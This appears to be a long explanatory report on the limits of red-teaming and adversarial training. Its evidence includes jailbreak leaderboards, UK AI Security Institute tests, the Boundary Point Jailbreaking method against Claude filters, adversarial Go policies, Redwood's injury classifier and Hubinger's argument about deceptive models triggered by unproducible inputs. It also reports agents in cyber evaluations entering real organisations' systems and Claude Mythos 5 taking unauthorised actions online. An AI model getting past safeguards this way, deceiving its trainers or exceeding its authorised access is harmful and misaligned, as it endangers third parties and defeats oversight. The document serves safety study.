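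The expert attacks also probed much the same weaknesses as the random ones. Across the ten combinations of domain with Grok or Gemini, the two sets' success rates ranked in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found. The expert's zero success rate on the other two models is therefore less of an independent check than it first seems.

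The estimate of over $14,000 is the same 95% limit expressed in money. Where the search found nothing, Timm and colleagues replaced the number of successes with 3 and calculated what an attacker would then have to spend. The technical estimates are the same $14,200 for every domain of both strong models and for biology on Grok and Gemini, where the random search also found nothing. The number mostly reflects how much searching FAR.AI did. It applies to someone who runs FAR.AI's toolkit in random order, and someone with a better idea could spend less.

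Even the costs for the broken models depend on the formula. FAR.AI's announcement gives $24 as the price of a jailbreak in Grok's weakest domain, cyber. A second estimate by Timm and colleagues discounts near-identical jailbreaks and adds the cost of confirming that one is reliable. It gives $206 for cyber, making it the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The models ranked in the same order under every formula they tried, so the ranking depends less on the choice of formula than the prices do.

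### What the judge may have missed

A tester can also report zero because automated grading missed successful attacks. In one evaluation, three graders running on GPT-5.4-mini scored each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and a reply counted as a jailbreak only if it passed all three. The team's red-teamers checked the graders by labelling 600 replies by hand. A second review of the disagreements found that the graders had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

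The graders missed a quarter of successes, which matters a lot when the bar for an attack is 75%. If the misses fell evenly across replies, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the graders missed a third of real jailbreaks, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score about 48, below the 54 it needs. The misses can't be quite that even, since the expert attacks produced ten biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. But the bar was stricter than 75% suggests, and some attacks that would have worked well for a real attacker probably fell below it.

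It's also unclear whether the miss rate applies to the models with no recorded jailbreaks. All 246 real jailbreaks in the hand-labelled sample came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The sample also included 100 replies each from GPT-5.5 and an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, but none was a jailbreak according to the final labels, so the graders had none to miss. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't change the comparison between models. This is surely right for the gap between 448 and zero, but less certain for the claim that the true number is zero. If the procedure missed half of the universal jailbreaks it tried, the 0.3% limit would become 0.6%.

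The definition also excludes weaker attacks, such as one that works on 70% of chemical requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, defends concentrating on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would have to do far more work and get worse results. That argument holds for long projects but is less reassuring when one detailed answer is most of what someone needs.

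### GPT-5.6 Sol before its release

OpenAI describes the UK institute's tests in the same document, more frankly than a company has to. They worked in rounds, with the institute reporting jailbreaks and OpenAI changing the system in response. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits, apparently with no loss of ability on public benchmarks.

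| | FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| When | Week of 13 July 2026, after release | Several rounds before release |
| Safeguards tested | Those of the released model | Earlier versions, which OpenAI changed between rounds |
| What the testers could see | The model's replies | Also the exact policy wording, the safety monitor's written reasoning and live labels from the filters |
| Attacks | 1,500 fixed combinations of mostly public techniques | Jailbreaks developed against this system |
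| Tasks | Written answers in five domains | Cyber requests, including long tasks with tools |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | Some in every round |

The safeguards changed between the two tests. OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks that the institute reported. FAR.AI therefore never tested the version that the institute broke, and its zero result might partly reflect those repairs. The other possible reason is that FAR.AI's attacks were weaker. The institute expects more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks, which favours this second explanation, though it is only an expectation. Someone would have to run FAR.AI's attacks on the earlier version, or have the institute's testers attack the released one, to separate the two explanations.

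OpenAI also points out that real attackers would not get the institute's access. This is a fair reason to doubt that an outsider would find a jailbreak within hours. A tester who can read why the monitor blocked a message knows what to change, while an outsider sees only that the message failed. But anyone who obtained the finished prompt could have used it on that version of the system without the extra access.

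The institute's result is more striking next to the other searches OpenAI ran. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on an A100 chip, or about 80 years of one chip's time. Four private red-teaming organisations also had access from 3 June, more than a month before release. With the best jailbreak from the automated search and the blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks on CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 83.6% for the model without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% early in the campaign and 0% after OpenAI had added protections. The 0% shows that the added protections work against the jailbreak that prompted them, but OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, and that it aims to make them slow and costly to discover.

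FAR.AI's search also found no working attack on GPT-5.5, which has a similar history. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that drew prohibited content on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied.

If every model can be broken with enough effort, the time to the first successful attack is more useful to a developer than a count of zero successes. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the institute's testers had broken every system they had tried, but some models that once took 10 minutes to break took 7 hours six months later. Getting past the safeguards on biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Lengthening an attack from minutes to hours helps a company because many people will give up, and others will leave traces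 that the company can act on.

### Why Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5

The other model with a zero had been offline a few weeks before FAR.AI tested it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), a US export-control directive had arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, ordering Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to comply, though the directive did not demand a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out.

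ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), a summary of press reports, says that the Commerce Department acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. By early July, Anthropic had returned the model to service with a new classifier that, according to the same summary, blocks more than 99% of attempts to use that method.

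Like OpenAI's 0%, the 99% applies to only one known attack. The protection also has a drawback for ordinary users. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Fable 5 has a wider safety margin than earlier models and may block harmless prompts when its classifiers can't confirm that they are safe.

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after the repair. Both models with a zero on the leaderboard had therefore received new protections in the preceding weeks, in response to jailbreaks that other people had found. The zeros are results for those versions in that week.

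### The attacks that the search left out

FAR.AI's attacks were all fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive searches such as GCG, which they call dynamic methods. They say these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress, but would have cost too much to run for so many attacks and requests. Leaving them out therefore matters most for the models that did best.

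One of the excluded methods, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, has beaten Anthropic's filters. Developed by researchers including Davies, it repeatedly adjusts a string of text placed in front of the request until the filter lets it through, and it needs no access to the system's internals. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it against the constitutional classifiers that guard three Claude models. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the filter, while most other jailbreaks in the study almost never did.

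The test used only 25 biology requests, and the models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) are older than Fable 5, so the figures don't apply directly to it. But a tester who had tried only the typical jailbreak in that collection would have reported a nearly perfect filter.

Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting them, from red-teamers at the British and American government institutes, and from academic papers. Most came from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards. By contrast, FAR.AI relied mainly on public sources, with a few techniques from its own staff. Public techniques are a sensible basis for a minimum standard because anyone can find them, but developers have also had the most time to prepare for them.

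### Scoring the jailbreaks that people find

A count of jailbreaks doesn't measure how much harm each one makes possible. FAR.AI's graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Earlier research had found that a jailbreak can make a model less capable, so attackers would get poor answers. Zhu and colleagues found that this effect shrinks as models improve. Averaged over the jailbreaks, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Opus 4.6, when allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without its refusal training lost 40%, so jailbreaks may reduce performance more on long projects. However, OpenAI's best automated jailbreak barely reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on the CyberGym exercises.

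Anthropic proposed a scale for such differences when it brought Fable 5 back, running from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (the letters stand for Cyber Jailbreak Severity). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, then released a first version of a common framework. Kumari (2026), in *Explained*, lists its four factors:

- Capability gain is the new or restricted ability that the jailbreak unlocks.
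- Capability scope is how broad or powerful that ability is.
- Ease of deployment is how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice.
- Ease of discovery is how easily others could find and reproduce it.

This should help a company decide which reported jailbreaks to fix first. A jailbreak that unlocks one outdated trick and takes a specialist a week to reproduce would rank below a short prompt that lets anyone use the model to write exploits. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026.

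The framework starts from a successful jailbreak, so it gives no score to a model on which testers found nothing, and it doesn't distinguish a model that withstood months of attack from one that nobody tried to break. It covers only cyber misuse, one of FAR.AI's five domains. Ease of discovery is also hard to judge from one discovery. The institute's testers could see the filters' labels and needed hours to break GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody has measured how long an outsider would take.

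The framework also depends on people reporting what they find. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, describes why many don't. Each developer has its own reporting channel, non-disclosure agreements can stop a researcher from publishing, and the company that assesses a report has a reason to play it down. Probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and the legal protections for security research may not cover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper has met these obstacles himself. Any public count therefore probably misses some working jailbreaks.

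## Does repeating the attack and the retraining close the gap?

Retraining a model on a new attack usually stops that attack, but a new search against the retrained model usually finds another. In the experiments so far, repeating this process has made attacks require more effort but has not eliminated them. Whether that is good enough depends on how soon the defender notices a new attack and how much harm each successful attack does.

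Gilmer and colleagues explain why the order of moves matters. Some attack procedures, such as drawing a random line across a digit, don't use the defender's model. They produce inputs from a fixed distribution, so a defender can train on samples and expect the next ones to look much the same. When an attacker searches against the defender's model, the inputs depend on that model's parameters. Retraining changes the parameters, so the next search produces different inputs and the defender has no fixed distribution to learn.

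Gilmer and colleagues suggest that the field might have avoided its cycle of publishing detectors for attacked images and then breaking them if papers had clearly stated the order in which the attacker and defender move.

### Go, where the rules list every legal input

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually of 361 points. They try to surround territory and can capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. An opponent may only place a stone on a legal point or pass, so the threat model is exact, although the game has about 10^172 possible positions. The score determines the winner, so the result doesn't depend on an unreliable judge.

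Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and it also searches ahead through possible continuations. The attackers could query the network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, as follows:

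1. Start with a randomly initialised network.
2. Play it against a frozen copy of KataGo, and train it only on its own moves.
3. When it looks ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once it wins often enough, switch to a stronger version of KataGo or let KataGo search further.

The first adversary trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

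Researchers repeated the attack on the patched version of KataGo and got an adversary that wins in a different way. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" adversary won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play far better than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

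The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. But a Go expert on the team learned its strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, which is already a long series of attacks and retraining. An idealised form of self-play provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training, which used over 15,000 V100 GPU-days, left a weakness that a human can learn to exploit.

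### Three ways of defending a Go program

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games when its opponent examined 4,096 positions per move.

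Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks, which had trained on such positions for more than twice as long. They also built two defences of their own:

- Iterated adversarial training had nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the new KataGo.
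- A new Go program used a vision transformer, a different type of network. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings.

All three defences did well against the old adversary. The December 2023 KataGo never lost to it, the network from the ninth round beat every adversary from earlier rounds, and the vision transformer lost 2.5% of games to it. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defence. The table gives the results for different amounts of search by the defender.

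| Defended program | New adversary | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Trained from an early version of the old one | 512 | 91% | New, not cyclic |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Old one, trained further | 4,096 | 65% | Cyclic |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Old one, trained further | 65,536 | 56% | Cyclic |
| Nine-round network | From the final round | 65,536 | 42% | Cyclic |
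| Nine-round network | Trained without the earlier rounds | 512 | 81% | Cyclic |
| Nine-round network | Trained without the earlier rounds | 4,096 | 4% | Cyclic |
| Vision transformer | Old one, trained further | 65,536 | 78% | Cyclic |

In the one new type of attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Training the adversary that uses this attack took 6% as much computation as training the network it beat. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and from a newer cyclic one to the training games, but the May 2024 network still lost most of its games to another cyclic adversary.

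The nine rounds did make attacks harder. The adversary trained without the earlier rounds won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but 4% at 4,096, and more training stopped helping. However, searching for attacks took 18 times as much computation as retraining, which limited how many rounds the researchers could run.

The rounds also show that a failed search for attacks can mislead. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversary did poorly against the newly retrained network, and a tester who stopped there would have reported a successful defence. But the final adversary later beat those networks. Tseng and colleagues conclude that they were no more robust than the last one and that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

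### A complete threat model and an incomplete search

A model can fail because the threat model leaves out inputs the attacker can use, as when a rotated image fools a classifier trained on small pixel changes. It can also fail because the defender missed some inputs that the threat model includes when searching for attacks.

In Go, every attack followed the rules, so the threat model covered them all and the fault was in the search for attacks. Most of the effective new attacks were cyclic, a kind the defenders already knew to look for. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. To a person these differences are subtle and don't make the attack harder to stop, and beginners can learn the defence from a short explanation. KataGo trained on many examples of rings, but its resistance did not extend reliably to rings of other shapes.

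Research on jailbreaks lacks an exact list of permitted inputs. Such a list would make robustness easier to measure, but to achieve robustness a defender would also need training that generalises from the examples found to the rest of their class.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may never explore unusual positions. The vision transformer also lost, which is evidence against the type of network being the cause. The attackers also practised against a frozen copy of the program for as long as they liked, so an operator who updates the program during an attack might defend better.

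Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still protect a Go program completely, because stopping any fixed attack takes little compute. Their results neither confirm nor rule this out, as nine rounds of attack and retraining produced mostly variations of one attack. They recommend finding faster ways to generate varied attacks.

### A filter for injuries in stories

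Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried repeated attack and retraining on text in 2022. It was interested in settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, and hoped to build a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a language model took three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that introduced an injury to a character.

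The classifier first learned from about 166,000 labelled snippets, mostly based on fan fiction. Ziegler and colleagues then attacked and retrained it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier rated as safe (1,492 training examples).
2. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, paraphrased those snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still got through (12,514).
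3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score (4,904).

People then took about twice as long to find a new failure. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Attacks made against the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start. Later Go adversaries also usually beat earlier versions of the defender. In both projects, retraining seems to have removed some old weaknesses without adding many new ones.

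Retraining did not reduce failures on ordinary text. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious snippets in a random sample. With so few errors, the test could hardly have detected an improvement. The low error rate came largely from a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets. A story generator can try again when this happens, but many other systems can't.

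Four months later, Ziegler (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, called the tone of Redwood's original announcement too positive. Using the tool, a colleague had taken about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, below the blocking threshold of 0.18%. Contractors had mostly found borderline cases because their instructions rewarded low scores rather than severe injuries, so the training data contained few examples of the worst failures.

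Redwood Research also suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the contractors' style. That would make attacks in the same style take longer to find without making the classifier much safer against other attacks. The researchers updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool, and many contractors reused simple tactics that worked. Redwood suggests many small rounds of attack and retraining, so that each tactic soon stops working and contractors have to find new ones.

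The Go results suggest that more rounds alone may not be enough, although nine rounds is a small number and the adversary was a program. Redwood doesn't regard its project as proof that the approach fails, because the classifier was small and its training wasn't well chosen. Redwood later found that the classifier hadn't even learned the adversarial examples it was trained on.

### Rapid response to new jailbreaks

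If some attacks will always get through, a developer can plan to repair the system quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with chatbots protected by a guard, a separate model that screens each prompt before the chatbot answers. Their best method has four steps:

1. Collect one successful example of each new jailbreak strategy.
2. Ask another language model to summarise the strategy and write similar attacks for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.
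3. Train the guard on these attacks and on harmless prompts.
4. Set the guard's threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.

The tests covered six attack strategies, with results averaged over three chatbots. With one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% for altered versions. In one altered version, a guard trained on requests written in a Caesar cipher or as ASCII codes faced requests in Morse code. Much of the reduction came from the invented examples. Across both kinds of test, the average success rate was 12% without them and about 1.3% with them.

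The altered versions came from a list the researchers had drawn up, not from a search against the retrained guard. They therefore resemble the fixed procedures that Gilmer and colleagues say a defender can learn. If new jailbreaks mostly recombine old techniques, the method may cover many of them. But the Go programs also became nearly immune to known adversaries, then lost to retrained ones. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might design strategies to exploit it.

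### Adapting image classifiers to one attack after another

*Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) proposed a similar goal for image classifiers, called continual adaptive robustness. Dai and colleagues later built a defence for it. The defender learns of new attacks over time, and K(t) is the set of attacks known at time t. The model's loss L(t) is the average, over images, of the loss under the worst attack in K(t). The definition sets two limits on this loss and a grace period Δt:

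L(t) ≤ δ_unknown, if the defender learned of a new attack less than Δt ago

L(t) ≤ δ_known, otherwise

Here δ_known is smaller than δ_unknown, so the model may do worse for a while after each discovery but must recover within the grace period.

Retraining from scratch each time a new attack is discovered is slow, and continuing to train on the new attack alone makes the model less robust to the old ones. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained against L2 changes had 69.7% accuracy under L2 attack, which fell to 45.5% after further training on warped images alone. Dai and colleagues add a penalty on how far an attack can move the classifier's scores from those for the unaltered image, much like their earlier variation penalty. With the penalty in both stages of training, accuracy under L2 attack fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

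The next table shows the classifier's accuracies, in percent, through four attacks, with the penalty and a training scheme that also revisits old attacks. The last column gives the training time for each step.

| Newly known attack | Accuracy under the worst known attack | Accuracy under the worst of all four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (initial training) | 69.8 | 31.3 | 17.2 |
| Warping | 55.8 | 15.3 | 3.5 |
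| L-infinity | 35.7 | 35.5 | 2.9 |
| Recolouring | 34.9 | 34.9 | 3.4 |

Each update took about three hours, and the whole sequence took 27 hours. Training from scratch on all four attacks took 61 hours and reached 37.4% against the worst of them, only slightly better than updating. On the two other image collections, training from scratch also did better than updating.

When the defender added warping attacks to the training, accuracy under the worst of all four attacks fell from 31.3% to 15.3%, mainly because the classifier lost resistance to L-infinity changes, which the defender didn't yet know about. The classifier recovered once the training also included L-infinity attacks. Retraining against one attack can therefore weaken a model against attacks the defender doesn't yet know about, and a test that covers only known attacks would not reveal this.

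### How soon someone notices, and what one success costs

Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a harmful reply soon after sending it, even if checking takes too long to block it. They suggest bug bounties and monitoring, which help most if well-meaning people find jailbreaks before malicious people find the same ones. The reporting obstacles that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe would slow this down.

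Dai and colleagues assume that the defender learns how an attack works well enough to generate it during training, whereas Peng and colleagues need only an example. The grace period starts when the defender discovers an attack, and an attack the defender doesn't know about isn't in K(t). A classifier can therefore meet the definition while someone attacks it undetected. KataGo came out in 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weaknesses before their own work in 2022, despite heavy use by enthusiasts and professionals. An attacker who had found these weaknesses earlier and kept quiet could have exploited them for years.

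Suppose people use a new jailbreak successfully 50 times a day, and the developer takes three days to notice it and one day to retrain the guard. By then it has worked 200 times. If the repair cuts successes by 93.6%, about three a day continue. That may be tolerable for insults or spam. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may be inadequate when a single reply can directly cause serious harm, but works better when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges, which gives the developer time to step in. Dai and colleagues represent the tolerable damage with δ_unknown, but their definition doesn't specify how large it may be.

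## Can any search stand in for the inputs an advanced system will meet?

Developers can repair only the failures someone has noticed, and tests alone cannot establish before release how a system will behave on every input it meets. Testers choose which inputs to try, and any claim about other inputs assumes that they resemble the tested ones in some way. This assumption is hardest to defend for AI systems that work for long periods without supervision, because some of their inputs don't exist until the systems are in use.

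### Nobody knows the distribution of attackers

For image classifiers, Kaufmann and colleagues build the assumption into their definition. They define unforeseen robustness as accuracy averaged over a distribution of attackers, 𝒜:

average over (x, y) and over A drawn from 𝒜 of [ min over x′ in S_A(x) of 1(f(x′) = y) ]

A is one attacker, and S_A(x) is the set of images that A can make from the image x. The term 1(f(x′) = y) is 1 if the classifier f labels x′ correctly and 0 otherwise, so the bracket is 1 only if f labels every image in the set correctly. Nobody can observe 𝒜 for future attacks, so the ImageNet-UA benchmark substitutes eight equally weighted attack types.

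The weight given to each attack type can determine which model scores higher. Averaged equally over the eight types, DINOv2 scores 27.7% and a vision transformer trained against L-infinity attacks scores 25.8%. If attackers used the JPEG attack twice as often as each of the others, DINOv2 would average 26.2% and the vision transformer 28.8%.

An attack type that isn't on a test's list has zero weight in the measured failure rate, however common it turns out to be. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of the attacks in a test, and 10% of the attacks after release are of a type the testers left out. The true failure rate could then be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. Running the same test with a hundred times as many prompts would measure the 1% more precisely but leave the range about as wide.

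Attackers also change their methods in response to the defence. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Attackers switch from attacks that no longer work to ones that do, so the attacks the defender missed become a larger share of those the system meets.

A developer can't avoid probabilities by claiming a result for the worst case. Cook, who writes about applied mathematics, points out that a worst case is only the worst of the scenarios under consideration. Leaving out far-fetched scenarios may be reasonable, but "far-fetched" means "improbable", so the choice of scenarios depends on probabilities.

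### Inputs that nobody can make yet

Some inputs can't be part of a search even if the developer has thought of them. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wanted a way to train models that never behave unacceptably. This is less demanding than always being right, since honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable. The obvious method is adversarial training against a program that searches for inputs that cause unacceptable behaviour. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* examines where this method fails.

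Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits from a public code-breaking challenge. It is the product of two primes, and nobody has published them. Suppose that a model follows this rule:

1. Check whether the input contains two numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048.
2. If it doesn't, behave well.
3. If it does, behave badly.

A computer can multiply the two primes almost instantly, but nobody can currently find them from their product. The search program therefore won't produce the input that sets off the bad behaviour, even if its designers have read the rule. Someone may well publish the primes one day, and the model might then receive them as input.

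Nobody expects a model to contain this exact rule, which is an extreme case of a condition that is easier to check than to bring about. Some conditions are even harder to test. Most cryptographers would expect some text to have an SHA-512 fingerprint (a standard 512-bit summary of a file) made up entirely of zeros, but nobody has proved it. If a model misbehaved only on such a text, a tester could not even show that the failure was possible.

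Hubinger is describing a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other aim later. He calls it a complicated question why training would produce such a model. This part of the argument is speculative. But inputs that testers can't make are also a problem for an honest model. A tester can write a false date into a prompt, but can't write the news coverage of an event that hasn't happened or the output of software that doesn't exist yet.

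Testing can also miss inputs because they take too long to find. If each further kind of failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, a thousand times as much testing finds only about ten more kinds. Millions of users may together try far more inputs than the testers did.

### Why familiar inputs also need a lot of testing

Suppose, more favourably, that deployment brings exactly the same mix of inputs as testing. Hubinger works out the chance of a failure when each step is independent of the others. He treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, which he calls conservative. If a model passes m tests without a failure, the chance that it fails at least once in n uses is

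n / (m + n + 1)

After a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 10,000 uses, 50% over a million and 99% over 100 million. Those tests do limit the failure rate to about 3 in a million, but a popular chatbot could reach 100 million uses quickly. If even one failure is unacceptable, the developer has to test the model far more times than people will use it.

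### Inputs that depend on the system's own actions

A chatbot's inputs come from its users, but an AI agent, which carries out tasks by running commands or browsing the web, also takes in the results of its own actions. If it can choose among 20 actions at each of 50 steps, there are about 10^65 possible sequences, and each can lead to different inputs. Testers can't collect these inputs in advance and reuse them, because a different model, or the same model after retraining, will take different actions and meet different inputs.

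Training one model to score well with a second model as its judge can similarly favour outputs that the judge wrongly approves. The judge may do badly on these outputs even if it was right on almost every ordinary example.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what can happen when an agent meets inputs its testers had not prepared. In each exercise, a model had to break into a mock computer system and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open, and in six runs the models got into the systems of three real organisations.

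In some of these runs, the model couldn't reach its intended target, looked elsewhere and came across real computers. From then on, it read inputs that no tester had prepared, and it saw them only because of its own earlier actions.

Anthropic found the six runs by reviewing 141,006, a rate of about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have included none of the six about 96% of the time. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were pursuing their assigned task and their instructions were wrong about where they were. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while the oldest carried on, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions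 from three incidents.

Hubinger worries about a model that recognises deployment and then misbehaves. Anthropic's models instead mistook real systems for part of a test. A model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested, so test results may not carry over if the model gets this wrong.

This can also happen when a test deliberately gives a model internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet in such a test. The models in all these tests ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic adds to released models, so the incidents don't show how released versions would behave.

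### Why searching is still worth doing

These arguments show that a search can miss something, but not that it usually misses most of what matters. If new jailbreaks mostly recombine old techniques, a search over those techniques covers many attacks that nobody has written yet. Image research offers some evidence that one kind of progress carries over to another. Kaufmann and colleagues found that robustness to unforeseen attacks has at least partly kept pace with ordinary progress in computer vision. Larger models and models trained on more data did better even without adversarial training, though their scores stayed low. This could be because different attacks exploit some of the same weaknesses and better models have fewer of them.

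A broad search, such as FAR.AI's, finds real weaknesses and can rank models by them. But the ranking may not hold for other attackers, as the human testers' success against Cygnet showed.

The strength of the evidence from a held-out test depends more on the number of attack types than on the number of images or prompts per type. If eight attack types were drawn at random from all the types that attackers will ever use, and a model withstood every one, the 95% upper confidence limit would still allow up to 31% of all types to work. Researchers pick attack types for convenience, not at random, so even 31% could be too low.

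### Why a test result needs an assumption

For any model that has passed a finite number of tests, another model could give the same answers on those tests and fail on some other input. Test results alone can't distinguish the two, so a tester needs either other evidence, such as an inspection of how the models work, or an argument that the failing input will never come up. For example, no test that anyone can run today would distinguish the model with the RSA-2048 rule from a well-behaved one.

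Inspection doesn't help if the attacker may supply any input. Suppose an attacker can make a hospital's real network look exactly like a security exercise to an agent. The agent should go ahead in the exercise and stop at the hospital, but it gets the same inputs in both cases. Its success rates in the two cases therefore add up to 100%, however capable it is, for the same reason that no classifier could withstand both of Tramèr and Boneh's attacks. If the agent always stops, it protects the hospital but is useless for the exercises.

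No useful system can therefore be guaranteed to behave correctly on unrestricted inputs. Developers can change what they search, limit what the system may receive or do, or promise less than correct behaviour, but each option relies on an assumption in place of the missing guarantee.

### Searching over descriptions or internal states

Christiano responded to the RSA-2048 problem by making the search program's job easier, letting it describe an input, such as "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing one. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. Christiano wanted it to be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for the search program to find a pseudo-input on which the model fails, if one exists.

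The method therefore needs a limit on which descriptions count. "An input that contains X" is allowed, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because no model could pass. Hubinger replaces this limit with a probability. For a description α, an overseer estimates how likely deployment is to bring an input that fits it and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on such an input. The training penalty is the largest product of the two:

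penalty = max over α of [ P(an input fits α) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given that it fits α) ]

A description with a 50% chance of coming up and a 0.1% chance of causing unacceptable behaviour has a product of 0.0005. One with a 1% chance of coming up and a 90% chance of causing unacceptable behaviour has a product of 0.009, so the trainer works on that one. A description that no model could pass does little harm if inputs that fit it are very unlikely in deployment.

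So nobody has to factor RSA-2048 to find the problem. But the overseer has to predict what the model would do with an input that nobody can give it, which requires a good understanding of the model's internals. Hubinger calls this transparency the core problem and thinks the approach has little chance of working without it. He thinks the hardest requirement is that a model exists that is capable, yet transparent enough for the overseer to be highly confident in it.

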